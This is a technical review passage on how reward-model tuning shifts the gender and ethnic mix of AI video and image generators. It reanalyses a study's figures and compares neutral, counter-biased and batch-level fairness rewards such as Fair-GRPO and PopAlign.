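A test that takes fairly little work could narrow this down. The untuned generator's 2,940 clips already include about 290 that show women. Scoring frames from all 2,940 clips with each reward model, and comparing the raw averages for men and women within each activity, would show what the reward models favoured in the generator's own output. If HPSv2.1 showed a large gap there, the mismatch would mostly disappear.

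### The same reward models on other generators

The study contains two other comparisons that involve these reward models, in which other teams did the tuning. InstructVideo is a version of the video generator ModelScope tuned against HPSv2.0. T2V-Turbo-V1 comes from VideoCrafter-2 and was tuned against HPSv2.1 and two models that score how well a video matches its text.

InstructVideo shows 76% men, against 74% for ModelScope. Cai and colleagues cite this as a sign that preference tuning may worsen gender imbalance, but the average change was not significant in their own test (p = 0.11). Only the increases for prompts about Black and Indian people were. HPSv2.0 had a clear effect on VCM-VC2 but little or no effect on InstructVideo, so a reward model's effect evidently depends on the generator and the tuning method as well as on the reward model's preferences.

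The male share is about 92% in T2V-Turbo-V1, up from 88% in VideoCrafter-2 (a PBS_G of 0.83 against 0.76, p = 0.009). This seems to contradict the VCM-VC2 result, where tuning against HPSv2.1 alone cut the male share to 61%.

Some of the rise may not come from the rewards, because T2V-Turbo-V1 is also a faster copy of VideoCrafter-2, and copying can change the gender mix by itself. VCM-VC2, a faster copy made without reward models, already has a PBS_G of 0.80. T2V-Turbo-V1 is only 0.03 higher, which is within sampling error. The combined rewards may therefore have changed the gender mix very little, and it seems too strong to conclude that they made the generator more male.

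It is still unclear why HPSv2.1 had such a large effect on VCM-VC2 and almost none on T2V-Turbo-V1. The two video-text models also used to tune T2V-Turbo-V1 may favour men enough to cancel the effect. They may also weaken it just by adding other objectives, since a generator tuned on three scores is less free to adapt to the quirks of one. The difference in tuning length, 10,000 steps for T2V-Turbo-V1 and 200 for VCM-VC2, doesn't easily explain the result on its own, because longer tuning should normally strengthen a reward's effect. Tuning VCM-VC2 again with the same settings, adding one video-text model at a time, would settle most of this.

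A developer would probably combine RM_W with a quality reward in a real product, and the T2V-Turbo-V1 result suggests that an effect seen with one reward model can disappear in a mixture. Cai and colleagues tested RM_W only by itself, and only on VCM-VC2.

### Steadier labels from frame to frame

In generated videos, a person's face sometimes looks like a man's in one frame and a woman's in the next. Cai and colleagues measure this with temporal attribute stability, the percentage of a clip's 16 sampled frames whose label matches the label for the whole clip. A clip with 15 matching frames scores about 94%.

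| Version | Clips with the same gender label throughout | Clips with the same ethnicity label throughout |
|---|---|---|
| VCM-VC2 | 88.5% | 56.7% |
| Tuned against HPSv2.0 | 98.3% | 70.5% |
| Tuned against HPSv2.1 | 94.4% | 83.3% |
| Tuned against PickScore | 94.1% | 75.6% |

All three reward models made the labels steadier. Cai and colleagues consider this dangerous because a skew towards men becomes smoother and harder to notice as a fault. They argue that HPSv2.0 makes the bias both larger and more persistent.

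The measure only compares frames within a clip, so a clip that consistently shows a woman scores as well as one that consistently shows a man. With HPSv2.1 and PickScore, gender labels were steadier and many more women appeared, so stability can increase without an increase in male skew. Some of the improvement in stability may also come from sharper pictures, which are easier to label. Viewers presumably benefit when a person's gender stays the same throughout a clip, whatever the mix across clips.

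The paper reports no stability figures for the RM_W version, where they would be especially useful. Tuning might have produced clips in which the person looks like a woman in nine frames and a man in seven, and the majority vote would count each of these as a woman. The paper also doesn't report that version's ethnic mix. Its tables contain no picture-quality scores for any of the tuned generators, which is a significant gap for a method meant to correct gender while "preserving aesthetic fidelity".

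### Changes in the ethnic mix

Cai and colleagues measured ethnic diversity for the three existing reward models with the 42 prompts that say only "a person". They used Simpson's diversity index, the chance that two randomly chosen clips show people from different ethnic groups. Seven equally common groups would give 0.86. VCM-VC2 scores 0.15, and the tuned versions score 0.13 with HPSv2.0, 0.09 with HPSv2.1 and 0.14 or 0.15 with PickScore. None of these changes is statistically significant, though the fall with HPSv2.1 comes close (p = 0.06). The results therefore give little support to the paper's claim that PickScore produces the most equitable mix.

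The scores for single groups appear to show bigger changes, including a large and highly significant fall in the over-representation of White people with HPSv2.0. Most of that fall seems to be an artefact of how the scores were calculated. The paper's definition subtracts one seventh from each group's share, but, as with the untuned generators, the program seems to have subtracted one divided by the number of groups that appeared. When fewer groups appear, it subtracts more, so each remaining group's score drops even if its share hasn't changed.

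Converting the scores back on this assumption gives whole numbers of clips that add up to 420 in every row, which is strong evidence that the assumption is right.

| Version | White | Middle Eastern | Black | East Asian | Latino |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VCM-VC2 | 374 | 34 | 5 | 7 | 0 |
| Tuned against HPSv2.0 | 364 | 56 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Tuned against HPSv2.1 | 390 | 30 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Tuned against PickScore | 371 | 36 | 8 | 2 | 3 |

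White people make up 87% to 93% of the clips in every version. Their share rose slightly with HPSv2.1, although the paper describes an improvement in balance. With HPSv2.0, the number of Middle Eastern people rose from 34 to 56, but their printed score fell sharply, as if they had become rarer. A second table implies slightly different counts but the same pattern. The paper also cites −0.4352 as a steep fall in Latino representation with HPSv2.1, but in the table that number is the change in the gender score for Latino prompts.

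With HPSv2.0 and HPSv2.1, the generator no longer showed any Black or East Asian people. They had appeared in only 12 of 420 clips to begin with, so the drop is small in absolute terms, but it removed what little representation they had. HPSv2.1 gave the lowest male share of any reward model in the study and may also have given the least diverse ethnic mix. A developer who tracked only PBS_G would have picked HPSv2.1 as the best version.

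RM_W's effect on ethnicity could be smaller, because each of its man-woman training pairs showed two people of the same ethnicity and so did not directly train it to prefer one group. But the generator's ethnic mix might still change if, for example, the features that RM_W associates with women are more common in the generator's pictures of White people. Running the 42 "person" prompts on the tuned generator would require only 420 more clips.

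### Equal counts and equal portrayal

Even a score of exactly zero would mean only that the generator shows as many women as men. The score doesn't measure what the women are doing, how they are dressed or whether they are framed the same way as the men.

The test prompts limit what the study can find out about roles. Each one fixes the activity and the setting, so a woman in a clip from the exercise prompt should be exercising in roughly the same place as a man. This helps make the count fair, but it removes situations in which a generator could give men and women different roles. A prompt such as "two people are talking in an office" could show whether the woman sits behind the desk or brings the coffee. VideoBiasEval has no prompts of this kind, although Cai and colleagues criticise earlier audits for missing the tendency to show men in charge and women in support.

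A generator can also portray men and women differently when they are assigned the same activity. It may show one lifting a heavy box and the other only posing beside it. It may make women look younger than men, or film them more closely. Clothing and make-up are a particular concern with RM_W, which may have learned to reward make-up or a dress. The sexualisation results for PickScore, described earlier, add to this concern, although they come from still images.

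So the tuned generator could show more women but portray them worse. The untuned generator shows about 290 women in 2,940 clips, and the version tuned against RM_W shows about 1,020. If 5% of the women in the untuned clips and 20% of those in the tuned clips wore revealing clothes that don't suit the activity, the number of such clips would rise from about 14 to about 200, even though PBS_G improved from 0.80 to 0.31.

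The existing clips would be enough for a first check. Raters who don't know which generator made a clip could record the person's clothing, apparent age, framing and whether they are performing the activity. The comparison should stay within each verb, since tuning may add more women to sleeping clips than to working ones, and people dress differently for bed. Men should be rated too. If both genders look younger and more polished after tuning, the reward model has changed the general style, but if only the women do, the correction has added a new stereotype. With 290 women before tuning and 1,020 after, even a rise from 5% to 10% in some feature would probably be detectable.

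## Whether a neutral reward model would do better

A neutral reward model scores matched pictures of men and women equally, so a developer using one would not have to decide which gender to favour, how strongly, or when to stop. Cai and colleagues rejected the idea because they expected a neutral reward to "merely reinforce existing imbalances" in a generator as male-skewed as VCM-VC2. They make this argument in two sentences and report no experiment that tests it.

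The paper claims that a neutral reward model would fail to correct the skew, which is almost certainly right. It also claims that a neutral reward model would make the skew worse, but this doesn't follow from neutrality alone and has little support in the paper's own results.

### Preserving a skew and reinforcing it

In the idealised calculation used earlier, tuning divides the ratio of men to women by e^(d/b), where d is the score advantage of women and b is the weight of the KL penalty. A reward that ignores gender has d = 0, which leaves the ratio unchanged. A generator that starts at 90% men therefore stays at 90%, whatever the value of b. It may still learn to draw sharper faces or warmer kitchens, for men and women alike.

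A neutral reward can increase the skew only through some additional mechanism. One candidate is mode collapse, in which a tuned generator produces a narrow range of outputs even when the starting noise varies widely. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Diffusion Alignment as Variational Expectation-Maximization*, write that existing methods often suffer from it, whether they use reinforcement learning or work backward from the score. Cai and colleagues tuned by working backward from the score, with no explicit KL penalty, so collapse was a real risk.

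But collapse doesn't have to change the overall gender mix. Suppose tuning continues until each of the 294 audit prompts produces only its highest-scoring clip. If gender doesn't affect the score and men appear in 90% of the candidates, that clip will show a man for about 265 prompts and a woman for about 29. PBS_G, as an average, is still 0.80, but a user who repeats a prompt will always see the same gender.

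Repeated selection can make the average drift as well. Suppose a developer generates clips, keeps the 100 best according to a neutral score, retrains the generator on them and repeats the process. By chance, the kept clips might include 93 men instead of 90, and the next round would then start from 93%. Nothing corrects these chance changes, so the share drifts until one gender disappears. If the share starts at 90% men, women disappear nine times out of ten. This takes many rounds if the developer keeps thousands of clips, and Cai and colleagues didn't tune their generator this way.

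Developers can also limit collapse. *Diffusion Fine-Tuning via Reparameterized Policy Gradient of the Soft Q-Function* combines a KL penalty with a store of earlier outputs, among other changes, and reports higher rewards with diversity preserved. That result and the warning from Lee and colleagues both concern the variety of images in general, so neither shows how often collapse removes women in particular.

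The study by Cai and colleagues gives very weak evidence of collapse in ethnic diversity. In its significance tests, Simpson's diversity index was lower for the generator tuned against existing reward models in all five comparisons with the untuned version. It halved from 0.054 for ModelScope to 0.027 for InstructVideo. But none of the five decreases was statistically significant, the one with PickScore was almost zero, and three of the comparisons share the same starting generator.

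The other candidate is a link between gender and image quality. A generator that rarely draws women may draw them worse, perhaps with more distorted hands. A reward model that penalises distorted hands could then give men higher average scores in this generator's output, even if it scores matched pictures of men and women equally. If clips of men scored 0.2 higher for this reason, the male share would rise from 90% to 92% at b = 1, and to about 98.5% at b = 0.1. The link could equally favour women, if the generator tends to draw them in a style that the reward model scores highly.

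### What the existing runs suggest

Of the reward models Cai and colleagues used for tuning, HPSv2.1 and PickScore are the closest to neutral, since their average reward gaps don't differ significantly from CLIP's (p = 0.62 and p = 0.41). Tuning with either one cut the male share substantially.

Cai and colleagues describe both reward models as woman-preferring and call RM_W "analogous to HPSv2.1", which is hard to reconcile with their own significance tests. If the reward gap is a good measure of neutrality, then two nearly neutral reward models greatly reduced the skew. If it isn't, nobody yet knows which reward models are neutral on this generator's clips. In either case, the results don't support the claim that a neutral reward would reinforce the imbalance.

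We can use the two purpose-built reward models to roughly estimate what would have happened in a run with no gender preference. RM_M raised the log-odds of a man by 1.64, and RM_W lowered them by 1.58. Suppose each change is the sum of the labels' effect and a drift that tuning would cause anyway. If the labels had equal and opposite effects in the two runs, averaging the changes cancels those effects and leaves a drift of about +0.03. A run without a preference would then have ended at about 90% men, almost exactly where it began.

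| Assumption about the two pushes | Implied male share with no preference |
|---|---|
| RM_M and RM_W pushed equally hard | 90% |
| RM_M pushed twice as hard | 85% |
| RM_W pushed twice as hard | 94% |

The middle row seems most likely, since RM_M's reward gap is about twice as large as RM_W's. The skew would have grown noticeably only if RM_W had pushed much harder than RM_M, and nothing in the paper suggests that. For each ethnic group, the equal-push calculation gives a share within about two points of the group's starting figure, higher for four groups and lower for three.

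This is an inference from one run of each kind. It concerns a reward model like these two but without their preference, and a neutral model trained to judge picture quality could behave differently. Still, the available numbers fit "preserve" much better than "reinforce".

### Three properties that people call neutral

The comparison is difficult partly because "neutral" can mean that a reward model gives matched images equal scores, that developers have removed demographic features from its score, or that its training data is balanced between groups. A model can have any one of these properties without the other two.

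Equal scores for matched images are the easiest criterion to test, but the match is never perfect. Abdel Magid and colleagues note that the images in their matched sets also differ in details such as earrings, facial hair and small parts of the background. A reward model could respond to those details.

An average can also hide preferences that depend on the prompt. Abdel Magid and colleagues tested VQAScore, which scores a picture by the probability that a model answers "yes" when asked whether the picture shows what the text describes. It ranked pictures of White people above pictures of Black people when the description was positive and below them when it was negative. These preferences would partly cancel in an average over both kinds of description, so VQAScore might appear neutral. A test of neutrality therefore has to measure preferences separately for each type of prompt.

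Balanced training data can mean several things too. In any set of man-woman pairs, half of the pictures show men, but if the man wins 70% of the comparisons, the Bradley–Terry formula gives men an advantage of ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. Equal numbers of pictures therefore don't guarantee a neutral reward model, and neither do equal numbers of wins. If the man won every fishing pair and the woman won every baking pair, the totals could be equal, and the reward model could still learn to prefer men for fishing and women for baking.

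The random-label control described earlier would be the simplest neutral model to build, since its labels would not systematically favour either gender for any verb. But it would learn almost nothing about what makes a good picture of a person. A useful neutral model would need human judgements of quality, which may themselves favour one gender.

### Removing gender from the reward features

*Neutral Reward Filtering for Fair Offline-to-Online Diffusion Alignment* proposes a way to keep the human judgements and remove the demographic preference. The method applies to reward models based on CLIP, which convert a picture into a list of numbers called features and compute a score from them. The paper reports that these features encode perceived demographics, so tuning can amplify a reward model's bias and narrow the range of people who appear.

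The method has three steps:

1. The developer labels a set of pictures by perceived gender or race and trains a linear probe, a simple classifier that predicts the label from a weighted sum of the features. The weights define a direction w in the feature space. Moving along it changes the probe's guess.
2. The program removes that direction from every picture's features by orthogonal projection. If f is the list of features and w has length 1, the filtered features are f′ = f − (w · f)w.
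3. The reward model computes its score from f′ instead of f, and tuning proceeds as usual.

Suppose a picture had only two features, sharpness and perceived gender, and its score was the sharpness plus 0.4 times the gender feature. A picture of a man (0.6, 0.5) would score 0.8, and an equally sharp picture of a woman (0.6, −0.5) would score 0.4. After the filter sets the gender feature to zero, both would score 0.6. A sharper picture of either person would still score higher.

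The developer trains the probe once and needs no demographic labels during tuning. The filter works with tuning on either stored preference pairs or groups of newly generated images. In experiments on SDXL and an older version of Stable Diffusion, the filter restored most of the race and gender entropy that tuning had removed, while preserving scores on other reward models and how well the images matched the prompt.

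Entropy measures how evenly outputs are spread across groups. With two genders and a male share of p, it is

H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

An even split between men and women has an entropy of 1 bit, 90% men has 0.47 and 96% men has 0.24. Suppose tuning moved a generator from 90% to 96% men, as HPSv2.0 did with VCM-VC2, and the filter restored four-fifths of the lost entropy. The generator would return to about 91% men. That would be a good result for a method meant to stop tuning from adding bias, but it would leave the original skew almost unchanged. Entropy also doesn't show which gender dominates, since 90% men and 90% women have the same value.

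The filter could even undo an accidental improvement. If HPSv2.1 lowered the male share by responding to gender itself, filtering its features would remove that effect and leave the generator closer to 90% male. If it responded instead to a style that happens to be more common in images of women, the filter might make little difference. Tuning VCM-VC2 against a filtered HPSv2.1 would therefore help explain why the male share fell, one of the oddest results in the study by Cai and colleagues.

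A linear filter removes a direction that one probe found to predict gender well, but other features, such as those for hair or clothing, may still allow a fairly good guess. A developer should train a second probe on the filtered features and see how often it predicts gender correctly. The filter may also remove something useful. When a prompt asks for "a woman", the reward model needs the gender feature to give a lower score to a picture of a man. So a developer should check the filtered model on prompts that name a gender and on prompts that don't.

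### Fairness constraints during reward training

Choi, Subramaniam and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness Aware Reward Optimization*, build the requirement into the training of the reward model. Their method, Faro, is for language models, whose preference pairs consist of two answers to the same prompt. Each pair also has a group label, such as a gender. Let P be the probability that the reward model assigns to the human's actual choice. One version of Faro, demographic parity, requires the average P to be nearly the same in every group:

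|average P in group i − average P in group j| ≤ γ,

where γ is a tolerance that the developer chooses. Another version, equalized odds, makes the comparison separately for pairs that the model ranks correctly and pairs that it ranks wrongly. A third makes it separately for each level of an attribute that may legitimately matter, such as age. Training minimises the usual penalty for wrong predictions plus a charge for violating the constraint, and the program raises the charge for as long as the violation persists.

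"Fair" therefore means that the reward model predicts human choices about equally well for different groups. This does not directly measure who appears in the output. If the label records the annotator's gender, a reward model could predict women's and men's choices equally well and still favour pictures of men, because both women and men might tend to choose those pictures.

The constraint comes closer to neutrality if the label records the gender of the person in the preferred picture. If a reward model gives men a fixed advantage d over women in mixed pairs, the average probability P it assigns to the preferred picture will be higher when that picture shows the man than when it shows the woman. Demographic parity with no tolerance requires the two averages to be equal, which forces d to zero.

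A small tolerance can still matter. With γ = 0.1, the model may keep an advantage for men of up to 0.2, the same gap as in the example of the badly drawn hands. With a weak KL penalty, that gap could raise the male share from 90% to about 98.5%.

Choi and colleagues also present a theorem on how fairness carries over from the reward model to the tuned model. Take a plain reward model and a fairness-constrained one, trained on the same pairs, and use each to tune the same starting model with the same penalty. The theorem states that

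unfairness with the constrained reward ≤ unfairness with the plain reward + a small error.

This is a comparison between two tuned models. It doesn't guarantee that either is fairer than the starting model.

The theorem also can't hold in general if "unfairness" means the gap between the numbers of men and women in the output. In the earlier calculation, a plain reward model trained on pairs that the woman wins 90% of the time brings VCM-VC2 to an even split at b = 1. The constrained model learns no gender preference from the same pairs, so it leaves the generator at 90% men. The proof assumes that a reward with a smaller violation can't lead to a tuned model with a larger one, which fails when the reward's bias offsets a bias in the starting model. The argument made by Cai and colleagues is sound on this central point.

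Choi and colleagues also show that tuning can raise unfairness by at most √(2 × KL), where KL is the tuned model's distance from the starting model. For a generator with a PBS_G of 0.80, this limit becomes useless at a KL distance of 0.02, where it reaches 1, the highest possible PBS_G. Moving the same generator to an even split takes a distance of about 0.52. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that a strong penalty keeps a model close to its starting point and so preserves its bias.

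Their experiments are encouraging for language models. On BBQ, a set of questions that tests for stereotyped answers, Gemma-2-2B's bias score on ambiguous questions fell from 14.7 to 6.8 with demographic parity, and accuracy barely changed (63.9% against 63.2%). Two other models improved less. However, the comparison is with the original language model, not with an unconstrained reward model trained on the same pairs, so some of the improvement might come from preference training in general. The reward model also chose among ready-made answers rather than being used to tune the language model, so the tests are weak evidence that fairness survives tuning.

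### The missing runs

Cai and colleagues compared five reward models but included no neutral one and no run without a reward. Both runs would have needed little compute, at 200 steps each. They also never tuned a generator against CLIP, their baseline for measuring reward gaps, although its gap was the closest to zero of all the models they tested.

The run without a reward is needed because the rest of the training objective might affect the gender mix independently of the reward. Cai and colleagues tuned on WebVid-10M clips, which show about 45% men for the activities they studied. If training taught the generator to imitate those clips, the male share should fall. If it taught the generator to copy its teacher, VideoCrafter-2, the share should stay near the teacher's 88%.

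To settle the dispute, a researcher could tune the same generator in four ways:

- with the reward weight set to zero
- against a reward model trained on man-woman pairs with random winners
- against plain CLIP
- against HPSv2.1 with its gender features removed

If every run starts from 90% men, a rise to 94% could mean either that tuning favours whichever gender is already more common or that it favours men. To tell which, the researcher could tune VCM-VC2 against RM_W for longer, until it shows about 30% men, and then repeat all four runs from there.

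| If tuning | Starting at 90% men | Starting at 30% men |
|---|---|---|
| preserves the mix | stays near 90% | stays near 30% |
| favours the more common gender | rises | falls |
| favours men | rises | rises |
| favours women | falls | falls |
| pulls towards the mix in WebVid | falls | rises |

Only the second row would confirm that neutral rewards reinforce existing imbalances. With 2,940 clips per version, sampling error on a change from 90% would be about 1.5 points, so the audit could detect fairly small shifts. Differences between tuning runs may well be larger than this error, so each run would need perhaps five repetitions with different random seeds.

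The researcher should also count the prompts for which all ten clips show the same gender. If 90% of clips show men, this happens by chance for about a third of prompts. But a clear increase from the generator's starting figure, with no change in the average, would reveal the kind of collapse that PBS_G misses.

### Where each kind of reward has the advantage

For a developer who has measured a strong skew and decided to reduce it, the argument for a counter-biased reward is that RM_W at least moves the output in the right direction, which Neutral Reward Filtering and Faro may not do.

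A neutral reward model suits a developer better when the generator's skew is unknown or likely to vary. RM_W would suit VideoCrafter-2 but not Gemini 2.5 Flash Image, which already shows mostly women. One neutral reward model could be used for both without adding to either skew, if it is also neutral on their output. The same applies to a single generator that favors men on some prompts and women on others. Training length also matters less with a neutral reward, because further tuning for picture quality should not keep shifting the gender mix. The developer doesn't have to defend a built-in preference for one gender, but still has to defend the skew that remains.

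A developer could also use the two reward models in sequence, tuning with the counter-biased one until the generator reaches the target gender mix, then switching to the neutral one to improve picture quality. The developer would then not have to choose between stopping at the right mix and continuing to improve the pictures. This works only if neutral tuning preserves the mix, which the missing runs would test.

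## Rewarding the balance of a batch instead of a preferred gender

RM_W favours women whether the generator currently shows 10% women or 90%, so the developer has to set its strength correctly in advance or stop tuning in time. A batch-level reward depends on the current mix instead. The program generates a group of images for one prompt, counts the men and women, and gives a higher reward to images of whichever gender is below its target share. The push towards women weakens as women become more common, and reverses if women exceed their target share.

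### A reward that changes sign at the target

A simple version gives each image the reward

ln(target share of its gender / current share of its gender).

If the target is an equal split and 90% of the images show men, an image of a man scores ln(0.5/0.9) = −0.59 and an image of a woman scores ln(0.5/0.1) = +1.61. The last column below shows a fixed preference of the same initial strength.

| Male share | Reward for a man | Reward for a woman | Woman's advantage | Advantage under a fixed preference |
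|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | −0.59 | +1.61 | +2.20 | +2.20 |
| 70% | −0.34 | +0.51 | +0.85 | +2.20 |
| 50% | 0 | 0 | 0 | +2.20 |
| 30% | +0.51 | −0.34 | −0.85 | +2.20 |
| 10% | +1.61 | −0.59 | −2.20 | +2.20 |

A woman's advantage over a man equals the generator's current log-odds of producing a man minus the target log-odds, so it measures how far the generator still has to move. The same formula works for other targets, without anyone deciding which gender to favour. If a generator shows 90% men as carpenters and the target is the US share of 97%, a man scores +0.07 and a woman −1.20.

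The formula also works for verbs that start with different gender ratios. In the earlier example, men made up 98% of the people fishing and 60% of those baking. When each prompt has its own group, women get an advantage of 3.9 for fishing and only 0.4 for baking. The groups must be separate because a prompt that shows only men and one that shows only women would look balanced if pooled.

A KL penalty changes where tuning ends. For a batch-level reward, the end point is the mix at which the reward for that mix and the penalty cancel out. With an equal target, the final log-odds are the starting log-odds times b / (1 + b), where b is the penalty weight. Here are the results for a generator that starts at 90% men:

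| KL weight b | Final male share, fixed preference of 2.2 | Final male share, batch-level log-ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 75% | 81% |
| 1 | 50% | 75% |
| 0.5 | 10% | 68% |
| 0.1 | under 0.1% | 55% |

The fixed preference produces an equal split at only one setting, and other settings can leave a large skew in either direction. The batch-level reward always leaves some of the original skew, but a badly chosen weight can't reverse it. This is probably its biggest practical advantage, since nobody knows the effective value of b in Cai and colleagues' method. The calculation assumes that tuning converges and that the program measures the gender mix accurately.

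### Both kinds of reward on one image generator

Chen and Foussereau (2024), in *Diminishing Stereotype Bias in Image Generation Model using Reinforcement Learning Feedback*, tried both kinds of reward. Their study was a course project at the University of California, Berkeley. They tuned Stable Diffusion with reinforcement learning and used an image classifier to judge whether each face looked male or female.

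Their first reward, R_shift, is the probability that the image shows the under-represented gender U:

R_shift = P(image shows U).

It is a counter-biased reward, though it comes from a classifier and not from a model trained on preference pairs. The second, R_balance, depends on q, the share of women in the batch:

R_balance = +|q − 0.5| for an image of the less common gender, and −|q − 0.5| for an image of the other.

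When women make up 10% of a batch, each image of a woman gets a reward of +0.4 and each image of a man gets −0.4. At 49%, the rewards are +0.01 and −0.01. The average reward over a batch is −2(q − 0.5)², where q is the share of women, and it reaches its maximum of zero when women make up half of the images.

For "photo of the face of an electrical engineer", Stable Diffusion initially generated mostly men. After eight steps of tuning with R_shift, the reward reached its maximum and every image showed a woman. The reward had kept rising after the images passed an equal split. Chen and Foussereau note that a single step moved the share by almost 12 percentage points, too much to expect tuning to stop at exactly 50%.

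The first test of R_balance used "mechanical engineer". The average reward started below −0.25, meaning women made up less than about 15% of the images. After 12 steps the mix was close to even, and a sample of 16 images from the tuned generator showed eight women. In a second test, on "computer scientist", the reward dropped sharply at step 20, then recovered and stayed near its maximum. With longer training, R_shift replaced one skew with its opposite, while R_balance returned to its target after the drop.

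This fits the theory well, but the experiments are small. Each run used a single prompt, the two rewards were never tested on the same prompt, and eight women in 16 images is consistent with a true share of women anywhere from about 25% to 75%. The classifier is also a concern, because its accuracy was 74% on a first set of 192 images and 81% after images with no identifiable gender were removed. The 100% accuracy in the abstract comes from only 16 images.

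Chen and Foussereau also noticed, though only subjectively, that faces looked more gender-neutral by the end of training. One reason may be that R_balance uses only the classifier's labels. The classifier labelled a face male or female if it was more than 70% confident, and otherwise labelled it "None", so a face that barely passes the threshold counts as much as an unmistakable one. A batch with eight clear men and eight clear women would earn the same reward as one with 16 fairly androgynous people, eight just past the threshold for male and eight just past it for female.

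### Earlier ways to aim for a mix

The general idea comes partly from work on text. In *A Distributional Approach to Controlled Text Generation*, Khalifa, Elsahar and Dymetman (2020) distinguish requirements on each output, such as "every text is about sports", from requirements on the whole collection, such as "half of the texts mention a female character". A reward that scores texts one at a time cannot directly express the second kind.

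The target is the distribution that meets the requirement while staying as close as possible to the original language model, measured by KL distance. If φ(x) is 1 for a text that mentions a female character and 0 otherwise, the solution multiplies the original probability of each text by e^(λφ(x)) and rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. The program uses samples from the original model to find the λ at which 50% of texts mention a female character, then trains a new model to imitate the resulting distribution.

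If 10% of the original texts mention a female character, λ has to be ln 9, or about 2.2. A fixed preference needs the same strength to bring a generator from 90% men to an equal split at b = 1, so a fixed preference and a distributional target can lead to the same result. Khalifa and colleagues calculate the strength from the target, whereas a developer who uses a fixed preference has to guess it.

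*PopAlign* (Li, Singh and Grover, 2024) applied preference tuning to sets of images. The researchers made the preferred set from prompts that named a gender and ethnicity, such as "Asian male engineer", and the other set from the plain prompt. They could not rely on generating many sets and asking people to choose the most balanced, because the image generator SDXL showed only six women in 100 images of a doctor and none in 100 images of an engineer.

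To make training practical, PopAlign then splits the sets into individual images, treating each as a good example if it came from a preferred set and a bad one otherwise. At the optimum of this objective, an image's implied reward is the logarithm of its frequency in the preferred sets divided by its frequency in the others. For doctors, with equal numbers of men and women in the preferred set, that gives ln(0.5/0.06) = 2.1 for a woman and ln(0.5/0.94) = −0.6 for a man. These are the log-ratio rewards from the start of this section, but fixed at the values calculated from the generator's original mix. PopAlign is therefore closer to a well-calibrated fixed preference than to a reward that changes sign during tuning.

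On 100 test prompts with 100 images each, PopAlign cut SDXL's gender discrepancy score from 0.417 to 0.184. If the score treats men and women as two separate entries, as its formula suggests, the split went from roughly 79:21 to 63:37. A version of SDXL that other researchers had tuned only for human preferences scored 0.294, so ordinary preference tuning also reduced the skew by accident, as PickScore did for Cai and colleagues. When a prompt named a gender, PopAlign's images matched it 99% of the time, compared with 100% before the tuning.

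*Finetuning Text-to-Image Diffusion Models for Fairness* (Shen, Du and colleagues, 2023) uses a distributional alignment loss, which gives each image in a batch a target gender. Suppose a batch has nine images of men and one of a woman, and the developer wants five of each. The program chooses the targets that require the smallest change in the classifier's probabilities. The four images of men that the classifier rates most likely to be women therefore get the target "woman", and the other images keep their current gender as the target. In the full method, the program averages over many random draws from the target mix and ignores images whose target is too uncertain.

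Shen and colleagues then trained the generator to move each image towards its assigned gender. Other parts of the loss keep the new image similar to what the original generator made from the same noise, but they allow larger changes to a face when its gender has to change. The developer can set any target mix. In one example, the researchers aimed for 75% young and 25% old people while balancing gender and race.

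In *Training Diffusion Models Towards Diverse Image Generation with Reinforcement Learning*, Miao, Wang and colleagues (2024) base the reward on a comparison between a set of generated images and a reference set of unbiased ones. Zhang, Tzeng and colleagues use several rewards, including ones for social diversity and human preference, in *Large-scale Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Models*.

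### Fair-GRPO and the count within a group

Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *HoloFair*, introduced both a benchmark for demographic bias and a tuning method called Fair-GRPO. The method generates N = 20 images for a prompt and uses classifiers to label each person's gender, age group and race. For gender, an image earns

ln((N − N_k) / N_k),

where N_k is the number of images in the group that show the same gender. With 18 men and two women, each man earns −2.2 and each woman +2.2. The program limits each reward to between −5 and 5, adds up the rewards for the three attributes and includes a KL penalty.

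The paper also gives a version for other targets, ln(N × t_k / N_k), where t_k is the target share. It describes the first formula as a special case of this one, but with two genders the formulas share only their zero point, and the woman's advantage is twice as large under the first.

Small groups cause problems when the target is lopsided. Suppose a developer wants women to make up 3% of carpenters and uses groups of 20. The target is then 0.6 of a woman per group. Even one woman exceeds it, so each image of a woman gets a negative reward of ln(0.6/1) = −0.51 or lower. Tuning would tend to remove women, even from a generator that was already at the target. Groups of a few hundred would avoid most of this problem but need more than ten times as many images per prompt. An equal target doesn't have this problem, because the errors for men and women cancel out.

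Chen and colleagues tested Fair-GRPO on two versions of Stable Diffusion. They report entropy, from which we can calculate the share of the more common gender but not which gender it was. For neutral prompts, that share fell from 75% to about 62% with version 1.5, and from about 57% to 51% with version 3.5 Medium. They also tested 3.5 Medium on prompts that described the person with an adjective.

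| Adjective in the prompt | More common gender, before | More common gender, after |
|---|---|---|
| aggressive | over 99% | 91% |
| intelligent | 98% | 91% |
| compassionate | 88% | 79% |
| poor | 85% | 73% |
| unprofessional | 79% | 76% |
| gentle | 72% | 63% |
| successful | 92% | 95% |
| professional | 73% | 79% |
| trustworthy | 57% | 64% |

The mix became more even for six adjectives and less even for three. Near-perfect balance on neutral prompts evidently doesn't carry over to "a successful person". It is hard to judge how much it should carry over, because the paper in some places describes its 10,000 training prompts as neutral but in another says they contain other adjectives.

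### Rewarding the best example of each gender

Onoda, Parmas and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Axis Max@K Reinforcement Learning for Representative Diversity in Text-to-Image Generation*, use a method called MultiMaxPO to score a set of k images without counting men and women. It scores each image separately as an image of a man and as an image of a woman, then adds the highest "man" score in the set to the highest "woman" score. Once a set contains one clear image of a man, another adds almost nothing to the total, but the first clear image of a woman adds a lot.

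If the scores are simply 0 or 1, and the generator shows men with probability p, the expected total is

[1 − (1 − p)^k] + [1 − p^k].

The first bracket is the chance that at least one image shows a man, and the second is the chance that at least one shows a woman. With k = 2, the total is 1.18 at 90% men and peaks at 1.50 with an equal split. With k = 1, the total is 1 whatever the mix, which illustrates why scoring images one at a time can't reward balance.

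With k = 2, the push towards women is proportional to PBS_G, so it weakens steadily as the mix approaches parity. With k = 16, a set almost always includes both genders even when 60% of the people are men, so hardly any push remains. Onoda and colleagues used k = 2 for gender. They also allow a different weight for each category. For two genders and k = 2, the optimum is where the gender shares match the ratio of the weights, so weights of 97 for men and 3 for women would aim for 97% men. They did not tune such weights for image generators.

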